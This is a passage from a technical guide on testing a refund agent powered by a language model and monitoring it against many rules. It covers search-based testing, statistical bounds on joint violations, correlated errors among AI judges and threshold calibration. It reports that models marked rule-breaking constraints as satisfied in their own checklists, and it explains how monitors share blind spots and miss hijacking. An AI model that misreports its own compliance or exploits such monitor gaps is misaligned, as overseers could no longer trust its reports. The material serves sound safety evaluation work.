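When a variable has many values, testers usually group them and assume that if the software handles one value in a group correctly, it will handle the others correctly too. This is often reasonable for ordinary code, where an if-statement may treat every amount above $500 alike, but it is much less safe for a language model. Reordering the rules alone changed some of the verdicts of Li, Zhao and Xiao's guards, so a polite question and an angry one about the same order could easily produce different behaviour.

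There is also no obvious reason why each failure of a neural network should depend on only a few conditions. Most branches in ordinary code test only a few variables, which may explain the pattern in the failure reports. A language model has no such branches, and its output can depend on every word in the conversation. The limit of six is therefore well supported for the payment tool and the ledger but only weakly supported for the model. Covering arrays are still an efficient way to choose varied scenarios if testers word each scenario in several ways.

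### Using margins to guide the search

Unlike a covering array, which fixes all the tests in advance, a search uses the result of each test to choose the next one. If the agent pays $480 without approval, it breaks no rule but is only $20 below the limit, so varying that test is more likely to reveal a violation than varying a test with a $50 refund.

*Many-objective search* treats each constraint's margin as a separate objective. For each unbroken constraint, the search keeps the test that came closest to breaking it. It changes and recombines these tests and runs the new ones. When a test breaks a constraint, the search stores the test and concentrates on the remaining constraints. Running 20 separate searches would be less efficient, because each search would get a fixed share of the time even if the system could never break the constraint it targets.

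#### Failures that come from combining features

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to self-driving software from the company IEE. The software has four features: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. Each feature sends its own commands, and an integration component selects which ones reach the brakes, throttle and steering. If cruise control sends a command to speed up while pedestrian protection sends one to brake, the integration component may select the wrong one.

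They count a failure as a *feature interaction failure* if the whole system breaks a safety requirement on a test that the responsible feature passes when it runs alone. Their search algorithm, FITEST, has one objective for every combination of a requirement and a branch in the integration component's code. The score falls in stages:

| What the test has achieved | Score |
|---|---|
| It has not reached the chosen branch | Above 2 |
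| It has reached the branch, but the integration component has not replaced the responsible feature's command with a less safe one | Above 1, up to 2 |
| The component has done so, but the car still meets the requirement | Above 0, up to 1 |
| The car breaks the requirement | 0 |

The researchers ran 12-hour searches on two versions of the software, repeating each search 20 times. Searches using the staged score found an average of 5.9 interaction failures in one version and 7.2 in the other. Without the middle stage, the averages were 2.1 and 2.8, and with a score that only rewarded reaching new branches, they were 0.4 and 1.8. The comparison somewhat favours the staged score, because its middle stage targets exactly the failures that the researchers counted. But IEE's engineers checked four of the failures, chosen at random, and confirmed that all four were real interaction failures that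 the engineers had not known about.

The shop could use the same definition if a coordinator combined proposals from a refund module and a fraud module. If the whole system paid a flagged request, the tester would give the same request to the fraud module alone. If that module blocked the payment, the fault would be in how the coordinator combines the two modules' proposals.

#### Tests that change while they run

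FITEST sets the starting positions, speeds and weather, then lets the simulation run, but in a conversation a hostile customer can choose each message after reading the agent's last reply. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) introduces MORLOT, a method for tests in which each input can depend on what the system just did. For each requirement, MORLOT learns a separate table that estimates how useful each possible change would be for violating that requirement in each situation. At each step, it usually follows the table for whichever unbroken requirement the previous step brought closest to violation, but it sometimes makes a random change to keep exploring.

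They tested TransFuser, a self-driving system, in a simulator where the search could change the weather, the light, a pedestrian and the vehicle in front. Each method ran ten four-hour searches on each of three roads. Adding up the roads gives the number of searches, out of 30, that found each kind of violation:

| Requirement | Random search | MOSA | FITEST | MORLOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
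| Don't hit vehicles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Don't hit pedestrians | 16 | 6 | 10 | 27 |
| Don't hit fixed objects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrive in time | 17 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Obey traffic lights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

FITEST builds on the MOSA algorithm. Neither did better overall than random search here, probably because they had to choose a sequence of up to 2,500 changes before the simulation started. MORLOT could react to the car during the simulation. In one test, it made the vehicle in front stop abruptly and drift out of the camera's view, and the car hit that vehicle.

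Random search did better than MORLOT on late arrivals, and the scoring may be part of the reason. As the paper describes it, the reward for this requirement rises as the car approaches its destination, which makes a late arrival less likely. MOSA and FITEST used the same scores and did even worse. They also did worse than random search on pedestrians, where the scoring makes sense, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation. Still, the problem with this reward is a good reason to check every margin before starting a search.

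A table can't hold every possible state of a conversation, so the shop would need another way to choose the next message, most likely a language model that plays the customer. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for vehicles and robots, in which large pretrained models help generate test scenarios and independent checks against formal specifications determine whether the results are correct. The paper sets out a research agenda, so it doesn't show how well this works.

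The privacy rule has no margin for the search to reduce, because a message either leaks data or doesn't. The tester can use the guard's score instead, but the search will then also find harmless messages that the guard wrongly scores as dangerous. A person therefore has to check the results.

### Breaking two constraints at once

MORLOT and FITEST look for many different violations, but not specifically for several in the same run. After the agent breaks the approval rule, the search drops that rule and continues with the others. To find a simultaneous violation, the tester has to add an objective for the pair of rules. Its score is the larger of the two margins, because the agent has broken both rules only when the larger margin is negative.

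This score compares margins in different units, so it can miss progress on one of them. Suppose a test leaves a margin of $200 on the refund limit and 10 minutes on the reply deadline, for a score of 200. If a new test cuts the reply margin to one minute, the score is still 200. If refunds were measured in thousands of dollars, the score would be 10, and it would miss reductions in the refund margin instead. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the *scale problem*. It also affects searches for an any-violation, which use the smaller margin. Such a search may spend all its time on a reply deadline that the agent can't miss, even though the refund limit would be easy to break.

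Their solution is to stop combining the margins. They treat the constraints like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, which statisticians call a *multi-armed bandit* problem. In each round, the algorithm picks one constraint and tries to reduce only that margin. The payout is the share of the margin that the search has removed so far:

gain = (largest margin so far − latest margin) / largest margin so far

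If the refund margin has fallen from $400 to $200, the gain is 0.5. If the reply margin has fallen from 40 minutes to 10, the gain is 0.75. The units cancel, so the two gains are comparable. The algorithm usually picks the constraint with the higher gain, but sometimes tries the other in case it starts to improve.

To find a moment when both constraints fail, the algorithm measures each constraint's margin only while the other is broken. A negative margin means both are broken at once. This works only if each constraint is fairly easy to break separately, since otherwise there are no moments to measure.

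Zhang and colleagues compared the bandit with Breach, a leading tool that combines the margins. They multiplied one quantity in each model by various factors, which is equivalent to changing its units. The table shows the average number of successful searches out of 30 for two of their properties, using one of their two bandit algorithms:

| What the search must achieve | Factor | Breach | Bandit |
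|---|---|---|---|
| Break a limit on either car speed or engine speed | 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| | 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| | 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| | 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |
| Get a bad fuel mixture while the engine is in a certain mode | 1 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| | 10 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| | 100 | 5.2 | 17.0 |
| | 1,000 | 4.8 | 15.0 |

In the first property, the factor applies to the car's speed. A tiny factor makes the margin for car speed smaller than the margin for engine speed, so Breach tries to break the limit on car speed, which is presumably the easier one to break. A large factor makes Breach target engine speed instead, and it almost always fails to find a violation. The factor hardly affects the bandit.

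The second property is closer to a simultaneous violation, because two things must be true at the same moment. The bandit again works despite the change of units, but only about half of its searches succeed. The experiments also combined only two conditions at a time. To search for an any-violation, the shop could give each of its 20 constraints a slot machine, but to search for simultaneous violations, it would have to choose among 190 pairs.

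### What a clean search shows

If a search finds no joint violations, the agent may still have some that the tests didn't trigger. In the IEE study, every search executed every branch of the integration component, yet some found almost no failures. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that varied inputs and high coverage of a neural network's internals provide only limited evidence that the whole system is safe.

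Whether testing finds a violation also depends heavily on the search method. In the TransFuser tests, MORLOT made the car hit another vehicle in 22 of its 30 searches, while FITEST never did so in 120 hours of searching. Even a good method can miss a failure. On the straight road, MORLOT found a traffic-light violation in only one of ten searches, so a team that ran it once would most likely have found none.

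The shop can precisely report its coverage of the conditions it chose. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe ways to measure this coverage for a set of tests in *Measuring and Specifying Combinatorial Coverage of Test Input Configurations*. The five tests in the earlier table cover all 24 pairs of settings but only 20 of the 32 combinations of three settings. A useful report would state those figures, how often the testers repeated each test, and which monitors checked the results, since a violation that the monitors miss looks the same as a run without violations.

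The testers should also store the logs of these searches separately from those of ordinary requests. Searches are designed to produce failures, so two violations that coincide in 10% of search runs won't necessarily coincide in 10% of ordinary requests.

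## Measuring how violations and monitor errors depend on each other

Suppose the logs of ordinary requests contain 40 runs in which the identity monitor and the privacy monitor both raised an alarm. Impostors may have got past the identity check and obtained other people's data, in which case the violations depend on each other. Or both monitors may have misread harmless messages, such as those from people writing on behalf of an elderly parent. In that case the agent did nothing wrong, and the monitors' errors depend on each other.

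Violations can depend on each other whether or not monitor errors do, and the reverse is also true. Dependence between violations determines how often the agent breaks several rules at once, while dependence between errors determines how much a second monitor adds to the first. Both affect which alarms occur together, so to measure them separately, people have to review a sample of runs and record what the agent did apart from what each monitor reported.

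### What the individual rates allow

Suppose the agent breaks each of the 20 constraints in 1% of runs, or 100 runs out of 10,000. If it breaks all 20 in the same 100 runs, the any-violation rate is 1%. If it never breaks two in the same run, 2,000 runs contain a violation and the rate is 20%. Every other arrangement gives a rate between these two.

These limits are the *Fréchet bounds*, and they need no assumption about dependence. For constraints with violation rates p₁ to pₙ:

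- P(at least one violation) is at least the largest pᵢ and at most p₁ + … + pₙ (or 1, if the sum is larger).
- P(all n violated together) is at least p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smallest pᵢ.

The lower limit on joint violations only matters when violations are common. If the agent broke one rule in 60% of runs and another in 70%, it would have to have broken both in at least 30% of runs, because the two rates add up to 130%.

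Violations are independent if knowing which other rules the agent broke doesn't change the chance that it broke this one. The table compares that case with the limits:

| Quantity | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-violation among 20 constraints | 1% | 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2% | 20% |
| Simultaneous violation of one pair | 0% | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% | 1% |

Assuming independence is fairly safe when estimating the any-violation rate, since the true rate can be at most 1.8 percentage points higher, but it is much riskier when estimating how often a pair of constraints is violated together, since that rate can be 100 times higher. The 20% limit is the union bound, which also gives thresholds that hold under any dependence.

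### Tightening the range with pair rates

Measuring how often each pair of violations coincides narrows the range. Let S₁ be the sum of the 20 individual rates and S₂ the sum of the 190 pair rates. The *second-order Bonferroni bound* is:

P(any-violation) ≥ S₁ − S₂

If the agent breaks two rules in a run, S₁ counts the run twice and S₂ counts it once, so the difference correctly counts it once. If the agent breaks three rules, both sums count the run three times, so the difference omits it. If the agent breaks more than three, the run's contribution to the difference is negative. The difference can therefore be too low but never too high.

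The *Hunter bound* gives an upper limit by subtracting only some of the pair rates from S₁. The chosen pairs must form a tree, linking all the rules without a loop. With 20 rules, that takes 19 pairs. If the agent breaks k rules in a run, at most k − 1 of the chosen pairs lie among those rules, since any more would make a loop. The run therefore still counts at least once, and the result can't be too low. The tree with the largest total pair rate gives the tightest limit.

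Suppose that five of the 20 rules concern payments and that the agent breaks any two of these together in 0.6% of runs. For the other 180 pairs, the rate is 0.01%. Then:

- S₁ = 20 × 1% = 20%
- S₂ = 10 × 0.6% + 180 × 0.01% = 7.8%
- lower limit = 20% − 7.8% = 12.2%
- best tree = 4 × 0.6% + 15 × 0.01% = 2.55%
- upper limit = 20% − 2.55% = 17.45%

The range has shrunk from 19 percentage points to about 5. These figures could come from a fault that breaks all five payment rules in 0.6% of runs, with everything else independent. The any-violation rate would then be 16.2%.

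The lower limit fails when violations overlap heavily. If the agent breaks all 20 rules in the same 100 runs, S₂ is 190% and the limit is −170%. A more general version works here:

P(any-violation) ≥ 2S₁/(r + 1) − 2S₂/(r(r + 1))

This holds for every positive whole number r. Setting r = 1 gives the earlier formula, and r = 20 gives exactly 1% in this example. The Hunter bound also gives 1%, so the two limits meet.

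All these formulas treat the rates as known. If the rates are estimated, the shop should use the cautious end of each interval. For the Hunter bound, that is the upper end for individual rates and the lower end for pair rates. The shop should also choose the tree on one half of the data and measure its pairs on the other half. If it uses the same data for both, it will tend to choose pairs that coincided by luck.

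### Estimating the pair rates

The shop can estimate the pair rates in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of ordinary runs and have people judge every rule in each.
2. For each pair of rules, count the runs in which the agent broke both, only one, or neither.
3. Divide the number of joint violations by the number that independence predicts.
4. Calculate an interval for that ratio.
5. Repeat the counts separately for each context, such as the type of customer or the time of year.

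Here is a possible result for 10,000 runs:

| | Privacy rule broken | Privacy rule kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity rule broken | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Identity rule kept | 88 | 9,832 | 9,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Independence predicts 80 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.8 joint violations, so the observed number is 15 times higher. For rare events, the Poisson distribution gives a 95% interval around the count:

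| Joint violations observed | Plausible long-run average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 12 | 6.2 to 21.0 |

For the identity and privacy rules, the ratio is therefore between about 6.2 / 0.8 ≈ 8 and 21.0 / 0.8 ≈ 26. Even the low end is strong evidence of dependence, but most pairs will give much less information. If the agent breaks each rule in 1% of runs, independence predicts one joint violation per pair, and observing none is still compatible with a true rate more than three times as high as independence predicts.

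Some pairs will also look suspicious by chance. When the expected count is one, a pair has a 1.9% chance of showing four or more joint violations. Among 190 independent pairs, three or four would do so, and each one's interval would exclude the expected count.

#### Reviewing only the alarms

Reviewing 10,000 runs is expensive, so the shop may want to review only the runs that raised an alarm, but this can badly distort the ratio. Suppose that violations of two rules are independent, and that the agent breaks each rule in 100 of the 10,000 runs and both in one run. Perfect monitors flag 199 runs. If the violations were independent within those runs, we would expect 100 × 100 / 199 ≈ 50 joint violations. There is only one, so the violations appear to be negatively correlated. To correct for this, the shop should also review a random sample of unflagged runs and weight the results. If reviewers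 read 500 out of 9,700 unflagged runs, each violation they find there counts as 19.4.

Using the monitors' verdicts instead of human reviews is cheaper, but it only works if the monitors' errors are independent. Suppose each monitor raises no false alarms but catches only half of the violations in the table above. The totals fall to 40 and 50, so we would expect 0.2 joint violations if the two kinds of violation were independent. If the monitors' misses are independent, they report about 3 of the 12 joint violations, and the ratio of reported to expected joint violations is still 15. If both monitors miss the same joint violations, they report 6 and the ratio doubles to 30. Shared false alarms would also raise the ratio.

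#### Looking for common causes

A high ratio doesn't prove that one violation leads to another. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 runs happen on busy days, when the agent breaks the approval rule in 100 runs, the reply deadline in 100, and both in 10. In the other 9,000 runs, it breaks each rule nine times and never both. If the violations were independent across all 10,000 runs, we would expect 109 × 109 / 10,000 ≈ 1.2 joint violations, so the ratio is more than 8. On busy days alone, we would expect 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10, which matches the number observed.

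Busy days therefore explain the whole dependence, and the shop should find out why the agent breaks both rules on those days. If the ratio had stayed high within each context, a more likely explanation would be a fault that makes the agent break both rules, such as hijacking. The distinction also affects forecasts. If the share of runs on busy days doubles before Christmas, the rate of joint violations doubles too, even though the agent hasn't changed.

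### When a copula helps

A *copula* models dependence without changing the individual rates. It replaces each monitor's scores with their percentiles, then describes how the percentiles of different monitors vary together. For yes-or-no verdicts on two rules, the table of counts already has all the relevant information. A copula is useful when monitors return scores and the shop wants to predict how often they will raise alarms together at thresholds it hasn't tried.

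A full description of which of the 20 rules fail together requires 1,048,575 probabilities. A model using a *Gaussian copula* requires only 210 numbers, which are the 20 individual failure rates and one correlation for each of the 190 pairs of rules. The copula assumes that the scores depend on each other in the same way as correlated normal variables.

The saving comes from an assumption that can fail badly for rare, severe events, in the *tails* of the distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, a Gaussian copula predicts the following:

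| How often the agent breaks each rule | Chance that it also breaks the other rule |
|---|---|
| 1% of runs | About 13% |
| 0.01% of runs | About 2% |

As violations become rarer, the predicted chance that a run breaking one rule also breaks the other falls towards zero. But if each rule is broken in 0.01% of runs, and half of those violations happen because somebody has hijacked the agent and made it break both rules, the true chance is at least 50%. Data from ordinary runs would hardly reveal the error, because hijacking affects only one run in 20,000.

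Other copulas, such as the one based on Student's t-distribution, allow extreme events to coincide more often. But choosing between copulas requires data on joint extremes, which the shop lacks. A copula is reasonable for predicting how many joint alarms reviewers will have to read, but the Fréchet bounds are safer for rare, serious violations.

### What tests of language models show about violations

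As with a guard's exact-set accuracy, the simplest prediction is that a model following each instruction with probability p will follow all n with probability pⁿ. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which each instruction has its own probability. Language models were given the same writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions, such as including a keyword or avoiding commas, and their answers were checked with code.

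They calculated the product of the individual rates in two ways. The table shows how far each prediction was from the actual rate of following everything, averaged over six models:

| How they measured the individual rates | Error with 5 instructions | Error with 10 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Each instruction alone | 21 percentage points | 34 percentage points |
| With the other instructions present | 4 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

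Multiplying the rates at which a model follows each instruction alone doesn't accurately predict how often it follows all of them together, because each instruction is harder to follow when there are others. Multiplication works well once the rates account for this effect. So in these tests, adding instructions made the model less likely to follow each one, but failures were otherwise close to independent.

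The result is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because positive dependence in some pairs can cancel negative dependence in others, and because Harada and colleagues had removed instructions that were likely to conflict. In a second test, on coding style, the prediction for six instructions was off by only 1 percentage point. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the maximum line length in only 2% of cases when it had five other instructions, compared with 97% when that was its only instruction. By the Fréchet bound, its chance of following all six can't exceed 2%, so almost any calculation would have come close.

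The shop should measure every violation rate with all 20 rules in the prompt, because results from a shorter list can predict the full list poorly. When Harada and colleagues predicted the result for ten instructions, a regression trained on up to five instructions was off by 15 percentage points on average, and one trained on up to nine was off by 3.

#### Pairs that interfere

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested all 231 pairs of 22 formatting and content instructions and subtracted the product of the two individual rates from the joint rate. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". Of the other 216, they report that about 12% failed significantly more often than the individual rates predict. That figure needs caution because it lies outside their own 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. They also appear to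 have measured the individual rates with each instruction given alone, which would mix the effect of load with dependence.

The pattern of interference is more convincing than the count because one decision by the model often determined several outcomes. In one case, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and followed the one to answer in JSON. That made it break four others, including one to write everything in lowercase.

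Anand and Chattaraj also found that the interference between pairs was only weakly correlated across models (0.23 to 0.28), so the shop should repeat its pair counts when it changes the model.

#### Longer lists and newer models

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write business reports containing up to 500 given keywords. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that newer models did better in a rerun about a year later, but it is a company blog post and counts keywords, which are much simpler than refund rules. An average like 68% doesn't measure dependence, because it could be the same whether the missing keywords were spread over all reports or concentrated in a few.

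*AGENTIF* (2025) is closer to the refund agent. Its instructions for agents average 1,723 words and contain about 12 constraints each. Performance generally declined as instructions got longer or contained more constraints, but longer instructions tend to contain more constraints, so this doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of constraints. Vasileva varies the number of constraints directly in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* and checks each constraint with fixed rules.

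#### Violations that persist

Violations can also depend on earlier ones in the same conversation. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave models research briefs with five to eight hard constraints, then pressed them over several turns to make their proposals more novel or add components. The models could still restate the constraints almost perfectly, but their proposals often departed from those constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but stretched or broke one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

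In one variant, a monitor named the violated constraints after each turn. It named a constraint again at the next check in 65.3% of cases, compared with 50.2% for constraints it had not named before. Kruthof warns against treating this difference as an estimate of an effect. It could arise without any persistence if some constraints are harder than others. For example, if the monitor named half of the constraints 78% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, with every check independent, the two figures would be about 65% and 50%. The monitor could also be repeating its own mistakes.

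The union bound also shows that the Opus judge's verdicts are inconsistent. When Opus checked Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals constraint by constraint, it marked 6.2% of the constraints as stretched or violated. No brief has more than eight constraints, so at most 8 × 6.2% = 49.6% of runs can contain a stretched or violated one. Yet when Opus scored each proposal as a whole, it found at least one in 75% of runs. On the items that both human raters and the constraint-by-constraint judge labelled, the humans found 61 departures and the judge found 26, which suggests that this judge misses many.

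### How monitors' errors coincide

A natural response to such misses is to add more judges. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of privacy violations. How much they help together depends entirely on which violations they miss:

| How the misses overlap | All three miss | At least two miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 5% of violations fool all three; other misses are independent | 5.0% | 5.8% |
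| All three miss the same violations | 10% | 10% |
| Every missed violation fools exactly two judges | 0% | 15% |

The middle column shows the miss rate if any one judge can raise the alarm, and the last column shows it if the shop takes a majority vote. A majority vote can do worse than a single judge. If all the judges miss the same 5% of violations, adding a fourth judge that also misses them can't reduce the miss rate below 5%.

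Unlike misses, false alarms are less common when the judges' errors coincide. If each of the three judges falsely flags 1% of harmless messages and any judge can raise the alarm, the shop gets false alarms on about 3% of those messages when the errors are independent but only 1% when they coincide. The shop therefore has to measure misses and false alarms separately.

#### Programs that people wrote independently

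The classic test of this problem is a 1986 software experiment by Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program independently and taking a majority vote of the outputs, assuming the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and they ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

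Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, given their individual failure rates. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Pairs varied widely around the average. Many never failed together, but in one pair, the first program failed on 71 inputs and the second also failed on all 71, which is the highest overlap the Fréchet bounds allow. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.03.

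Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. The students had not copied from each other, and common failures occurred across the two universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

Knight and Leveson caution that their result might not extend to other applications, and each program had at most about 1,000 lines. Supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to show that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures.

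#### Language models that share mistakes

Language models also seem to make correlated errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Even if each model had been wrong 70% of the time, independent errors would have produced about 0.02 such questions. A few of the 160 may have wrong answer keys, but that could hardly explain the whole difference.

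In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Guards from two leading vendors may therefore be less diverse than they seem.

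The 60% is how often the two models agree when both are wrong, not the share of questions that both get wrong. This measure is useless for monitors with yes-or-no verdicts, because a question like "does this message leak data?" has only one wrong answer, so two wrong monitors always agree. For these monitors, the relevant measure is how often both are wrong.

A better measure for this purpose is *error consistency*, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend to models that return probabilities. It compares the share of cases in which both monitors are right or both are wrong, c_obs, with the share that independence predicts, c_exp:

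k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two judges each catch 90% of violations. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of violations and both wrong on 1%, so c_exp = 0.82. If they actually miss the same 6%, they both catch the same 86%, and c_obs = 0.92. Then k = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56. A k of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means they coincide completely. The shop should calculate k separately for real violations and harmless cases, because harmless cases are so common that combining the two would hide the misses.

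Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. If the refund agent and its guard share a blind spot, the guard may approve the mistakes the agent tends to make. The agent's own checks are probably even less independent. In Kruthof's experiment, the models' final checklists included 229 constraints that the judge considered stretched or violated. The models marked 223 of these as satisfied and flagged none.

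Taking a majority vote among monitors doesn't necessarily correct their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. A system that raises an alarm when any single monitor flags a violation can catch violations that most monitors miss, but it also raises more false alarms.

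#### Making errors less dependent

The most promising way to reduce shared errors is to give monitors different evidence. A language model that reads messages and a program that compares every address in an outgoing message with the customer's account will probably fail for different reasons, while two language models that read the same message are more likely to fail together. Labelling each fact once and reusing the label, as advised earlier, saves computation but makes monitors share errors. If the labeller misses a fraud flag, the monitors for the fraud rule and the silence rule are both wrong.

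Whatever the design, the shop needs many real violations to confirm that the monitors rarely miss the same ones. To show with 95% confidence that three judges jointly miss at most 0.1% of violations, reviewers would need about 3,000 independent violations with no joint miss. With only 50 violations and no joint miss, the shop can only claim a rate below about 6%. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

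## Setting thresholds for all constraints at once

The shop could set a threshold for each monitor separately, but the errors of 20 monitors add up, and the shop will rarely have enough data to work out how those errors depend on each other. Several statistical methods control all the errors together without that knowledge, though their guarantees differ.

### Three promises

Suppose the shop blocks a message if its score for any rule exceeds that rule's threshold, and wants to limit how many bad messages reach customers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines *risk* as the average loss on a new case, where the loss is a number that is high when the system does badly. Here, the loss for a rule is 1 if a message breaks the rule and reaches the customer, and 0 otherwise. The risk for that rule is then the share of all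 messages that break it and reach the customer.

Depending on how engineers calculate the thresholds from a calibration set, they can make one of these promises:

- The *average promise*: each rule's risk is at most 5%, averaged over all the calibration sets that the shop might have drawn.
- The *high-confidence promise*: with a probability of at least 90%, the shop has drawn a calibration set that keeps all 20 risks at or below 5%.
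- The *next-case promise*: with a probability of at least 95%, the next message doesn't reach the customer while breaking any rule.

The average promise can hold even when every message breaks a rule. Suppose that out of every 100 messages, five get through and break the privacy rule, a different five get through and break the approval rule, and so on for all 20 rules. Each risk is exactly 5%, so the shop keeps the average promise, but together the violations cover all 100 messages.

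The average promise also doesn't protect a shop from an unlucky calibration set. If half of the possible calibration sets lead to a privacy risk of 2% and the other half to 8%, the average is 5%, but a shop that draws one of the 8% sets will exceed its budget for as long as it keeps that threshold. The high-confidence promise limits the chance of exceeding the budget this way to 10%, although it still allows every message to break some rule.

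To turn the high-confidence guarantee into a guarantee about the next message, the shop has to lower the limit on each risk. If all 20 risks are at most 0.2% with 99% confidence, the probability that the next message gets through and breaks a rule is at most 20 × 0.2% + 1% = 5%.

All three promises can also cover false alarms. The loss is then 1 when a monitor flags a harmless message.

### Splitting the error budget

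Suppose the shop accepts a 5% chance that the next harmless message sets off any of the 20 monitors. By the union bound, it can stay within this limit by capping each monitor's false-alarm probability at 5% / 20 = 0.25%. Statisticians call this equal split the *Bonferroni correction*. Each monitor then raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.0025.

The correction works under any dependence among the constraints, but it needs a lot of calibration data. With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a p-value of 0.0025 requires at least 399 cases. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the monitor can never raise an alarm.

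#### Unequal shares

The shares don't have to be equal, as long as they add up to 5%. Suppose 15 of the monitors only read tool calls, and the engineers are confident that these monitors together raise false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of messages. The other five can then split the remaining 4.8%, or 0.96% each, which is almost four times the equal share. Each of these five monitors needs only 104 calibration cases.

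Control engineers face the same choice when they plan under a *joint chance constraint*, which requires several conditions to hold together with at least a given probability. Deciding how much of the permitted failure probability each condition gets is called *risk allocation*. If a drone has to fly past several obstacles in gusty wind, equal shares require it to keep a wide distance from every obstacle, including the one it has to squeeze past. A better plan gives nearly all the risk to that obstacle, because the drone has almost no chance of hitting the others. Engineers can find such a plan by starting with equal shares, moving risk from the conditions that don't restrict the route to those that do, and planning again.

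The shop can do the same with its monitors, but it has to choose the shares before it looks at the calibration cases. If it tries many splits on the same cases and keeps the one that looks best, the calculated error rates will be too low. It should also consider how serious the errors are. For example, it may not want to give payments after a fraud flag a large share of the budget for missed violations just because those are hard to detect.

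### Testing candidate settings

The shop can list candidate threshold settings and test which are safe, instead of calculating thresholds directly. *Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a general method for doing this with the high-confidence promise. The shop fixes the candidates in advance and calculates a p-value for each one, under the assumption that its risk is above the budget. It can then use any candidate whose p-value is low enough after correcting for the number of candidates.

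Suppose the shop has 200 independent messages that leaked data, and wants its privacy guard to miss at most 5% of leaks. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but more misses. If the guard really missed 5%, it would miss 10 of the 200 on average. The p-value is the chance that such a guard would miss as few leaks as the shop observed, or fewer:

| Alarm threshold | Leaks missed | p-value | Limit, equal split | Limit, Holm |
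|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.124 | 0.025 | 0.1 |

The shop accepts a 10% chance of certifying an unsafe threshold. Splitting that 10% equally among the four candidate thresholds gives each a limit of 0.025, which certifies only 0.3 and 0.4.

*Holm's method* can certify more thresholds from the same data. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 10% / 4, the next with 10% / 3, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Here it also certifies 0.5, so the shop can use that threshold and get fewer false alarms.

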